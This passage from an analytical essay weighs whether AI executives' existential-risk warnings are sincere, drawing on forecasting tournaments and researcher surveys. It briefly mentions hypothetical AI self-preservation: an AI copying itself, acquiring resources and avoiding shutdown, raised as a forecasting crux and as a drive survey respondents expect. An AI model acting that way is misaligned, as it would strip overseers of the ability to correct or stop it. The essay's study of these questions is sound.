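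Still, asking for governments to have the power to delay the company's main product, as Amodei did, would be an odd way to sell shares, because investors would normally count that power as a serious risk. American law also requires companies to disclose material risks when they offer shares, so some of what looks like dramatic marketing in a prospectus may be legal caution. Alberto himself believes Amodei is mostly honest, because Amodei called for safety rules long before he had the power to influence them.

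Academics have made the incentive charge too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many made bold claims with little support. They argue that alarming claims bring influential figures such as Musk, Altman, Thiel and Andreessen attention, political power and venture capital. But a review of papers can test the arguments in them, not the motives of businessmen. Their list also mixes people who spread the alarm with people who campaign against it, such as Andreessen, who calls the fear of extinction a category error.

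### What the replies leave open

One reply is that most of the industry doesn't behave as the charge predicts. If fear of extinction were good for business, Nvidia and the largest technology companies should be spreading it. In late 2024, Obsolete reviewed their leaders' statements and found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company to say explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television in 2023, called for regulation and avoided the question.

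This is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about any one company, because companies in different positions can profit from different messages. The paper *Open (For Business)* describes how two companies with close ties to Microsoft lobbied in seemingly opposite directions. GitHub, which depends on open-source programmers, wanted exemptions for open-source AI, while OpenAI argued that models above a certain threshold shouldn't be open, and Microsoft could gain from both positions.

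The second reply is that Legg, Musk and Altman all described the danger before they had a large AI business to protect, so they could not have invented the fear in 2011 or 2015 to defend products that didn't exist. But an early warning only shows what someone believed at the time. They might later stop believing it and keep repeating it because it had become useful. A warning can also be useful from the start, as Hassabis's warning to Musk was.

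A third reply is that leaders have said the same things in private. The emails from Musk's lawsuit show OpenAI's founders worrying that one person might control AGI. More recently, Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed that executives soften their language for the press but "express fear privately", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If he is right, leaders have been understating their fear in public, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts.

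Private statements are good evidence against lying, but they can't rule out self-deception. A person whose fortune depends on building AGI has a motive to believe both that it is coming soon and that he is the right person to build it. He could believe this completely and say it to his closest friends. Bengio described similar motivated reasoning in himself, though it kept him from worrying. Outsiders also can't check the conversations Coxon describes.

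The fourth reply is that people have paid a price for their views. An action is evidence of sincerity if a sincere person would be much more likely to take it than an insincere one. If someone starts with even odds that a leader is sincere, the probability after an action $a$ is

$$\frac{P(a\mid\text{sincere})}{P(a\mid\text{sincere})+P(a\mid\text{insincere})}.$$

Suppose 90% of sincere leaders would issue a public warning, and so would 60% of insincere ones, because warnings require little sacrifice and attract attention. A warning would then raise the probability that a leader is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If half of sincere leaders but only 10% of insincere ones would delay an important model, a delay would raise that probability from 50% to 83%.

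That is why Anthropic's delay in 2026 is stronger evidence of sincerity than its essays. But the share sale makes the delay harder to interpret. If looking responsible helps to sell shares, perhaps 30% of insincere leaders would accept a six-week delay, and the probability that a leader who accepts one is sincere falls back to about 63%. Coxon's resignation is easier to interpret, but it shows his beliefs, not Altman's or Amodei's.

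Proof that a leader is sincere would only partly answer the charge of regulatory capture, because he can fear extinction and still choose the remedy that burdens his company least. Altman's positions from 2023 to 2025 fit that description fairly well.

### Two attempts to make the experts agree

Studies of larger groups can show how beliefs about AI risk usually change, without relying on a few famous people's accounts of themselves. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a persuasion tournament with 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", who had earned the title by predicting political and economic events unusually well. Participants worked alone at first and then in teams, where they could earn rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

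The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to close the gap, possibly because people hadn't spent enough time understanding the other side, so the institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023.

This time it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, whom it found through the staff of Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community. The participants had eight weeks to read, discuss the question and join video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

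The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4, so the warnings that spring may have reassured some of the people who agreed with them.

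Arguments about other subjects can also produce little change in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

The institute also asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. One of its examples is a worried person who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance of some reassuring event, after which she would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, she would raise it to 29.7%. These two possibilities have to average out to what she believes now:

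$$0.2\times6.2\%+0.8\times29.7\%\approx25\%.$$

The best question the two sides found was whether evaluators would discover an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. By their own estimate, even dramatic evidence within a few years would leave most of their disagreement in place.

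Their starting assumptions explain more of it. The sceptics tended to think the world changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The worried group thought about what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Another of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably because people would assume their peers had learned something new, but they might also just want to agree with their friends. The effects of evidence and peers are therefore hard to separate, even in a study designed for the purpose.

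The disagreement was much smaller over a longer period, so it was partly about when AI would be dangerous, not only whether it would be. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), based on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, stresses that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. For an outcome that included extinction, large falls in population or very low wellbeing, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median worried participant 40%.

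### What surveys of AI researchers add

Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had 111 respondents, about 10% of the people he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that might resist.

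Field thinks much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of his respondents said they knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence or knew it well. People who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk. 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many respondents therefore accepted something like the conclusion without knowing the term.

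He also tested persuasion directly by having each respondent read one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect. Russell's book similarly had little effect on Bengio when he read it before ChatGPT came out.

A live event seems to have had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion, and that people who already knew the subject moved least. The result fits the peer explanation for newcomers, such as Musk in 2012. But the audience answered right after hearing the speakers, and nobody knows how many still held the same view a month later.

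The surveys by AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace and colleagues' work, are the best evidence on how opinion has changed across the field. The group ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed almost 20,000 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The forecast year for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task had moved from 2047 to 2042.

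These dates don't fit easily with a simple explanation based on evidence. In 2023, just after ChatGPT, the timeline had shortened far more, but the median risk estimate hadn't changed. That estimate doubled a year later, when the timeline shortened by only five years. Perhaps people need time to work out what a shorter timeline means. But respondents also tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their answer. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, already gave at least 10%. In 2024, across all three versions of the question, 51% did.

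Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association in America, declined to answer the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others refused for the same reason, the results overstate how worried the field is. Worried researchers who were too busy to answer would bias the results the other way.

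*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher figures from 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But their examples of a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses, which is far less severe than extinction. They also answered in three rounds as part of a Delphi study, a method that deliberately uses peer influence, since participants normally see how the group answered before they answer again.

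### How a community passes on its views

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied peer influence more closely in their 2024 paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and examine how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

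Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people discuss AI and how to do the most good. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time. At each step, the people who persuade her also help her find the next opportunity. Money made this easier, particularly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of the community's projects before his exchange collapsed.

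The study shows how peers and incentives can reinforce each other, since a young researcher's friends, employers and funders may all share the same view. It doesn't measure how many people the community persuaded and how many joined because they already agreed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people who don't share their premises.

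The same concern applies to the companies' influence on everyone else. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, writing in the special issue that included Ahmed's paper, argued that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. A researcher who hopes for a job or computing power from a large company has a reason not to call its work dangerous. Researchers whose salaries come from a safety foundation have the opposite incentive.

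### From thousands of researchers to a few executives

We can learn very little about Altman, Amodei, Musk or Hinton from the percentages in these studies. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Executives also see unreleased models and incidents months before anyone else, so evidence could affect them sooner than it affects a professor, and they have far more to gain or lose. A chief executive who publicly raises his estimate from 5% to 10% may have to explain it to investors, senators and his own staff, while a survey respondent risks nothing by making the same change.

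The findings about how people change their minds apply better to executives. In the institute's debate and in Field's experiment, arguments alone hardly changed the minds of people who already had a view. Executives are probably no different, so when one reverses a position, the cause is more likely to be a new result, a new incentive or new colleagues than an argument alone. Arguments are more likely to persuade people who are new to the subject, as many in the Harvard audience were.

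The surveys don't follow individuals, however. The record of the four leaders does, but they were answering different questions, usually in public. A direct test would be to ask the same executives one precisely worded question in private every year, and publish the answers only after they had left their companies.
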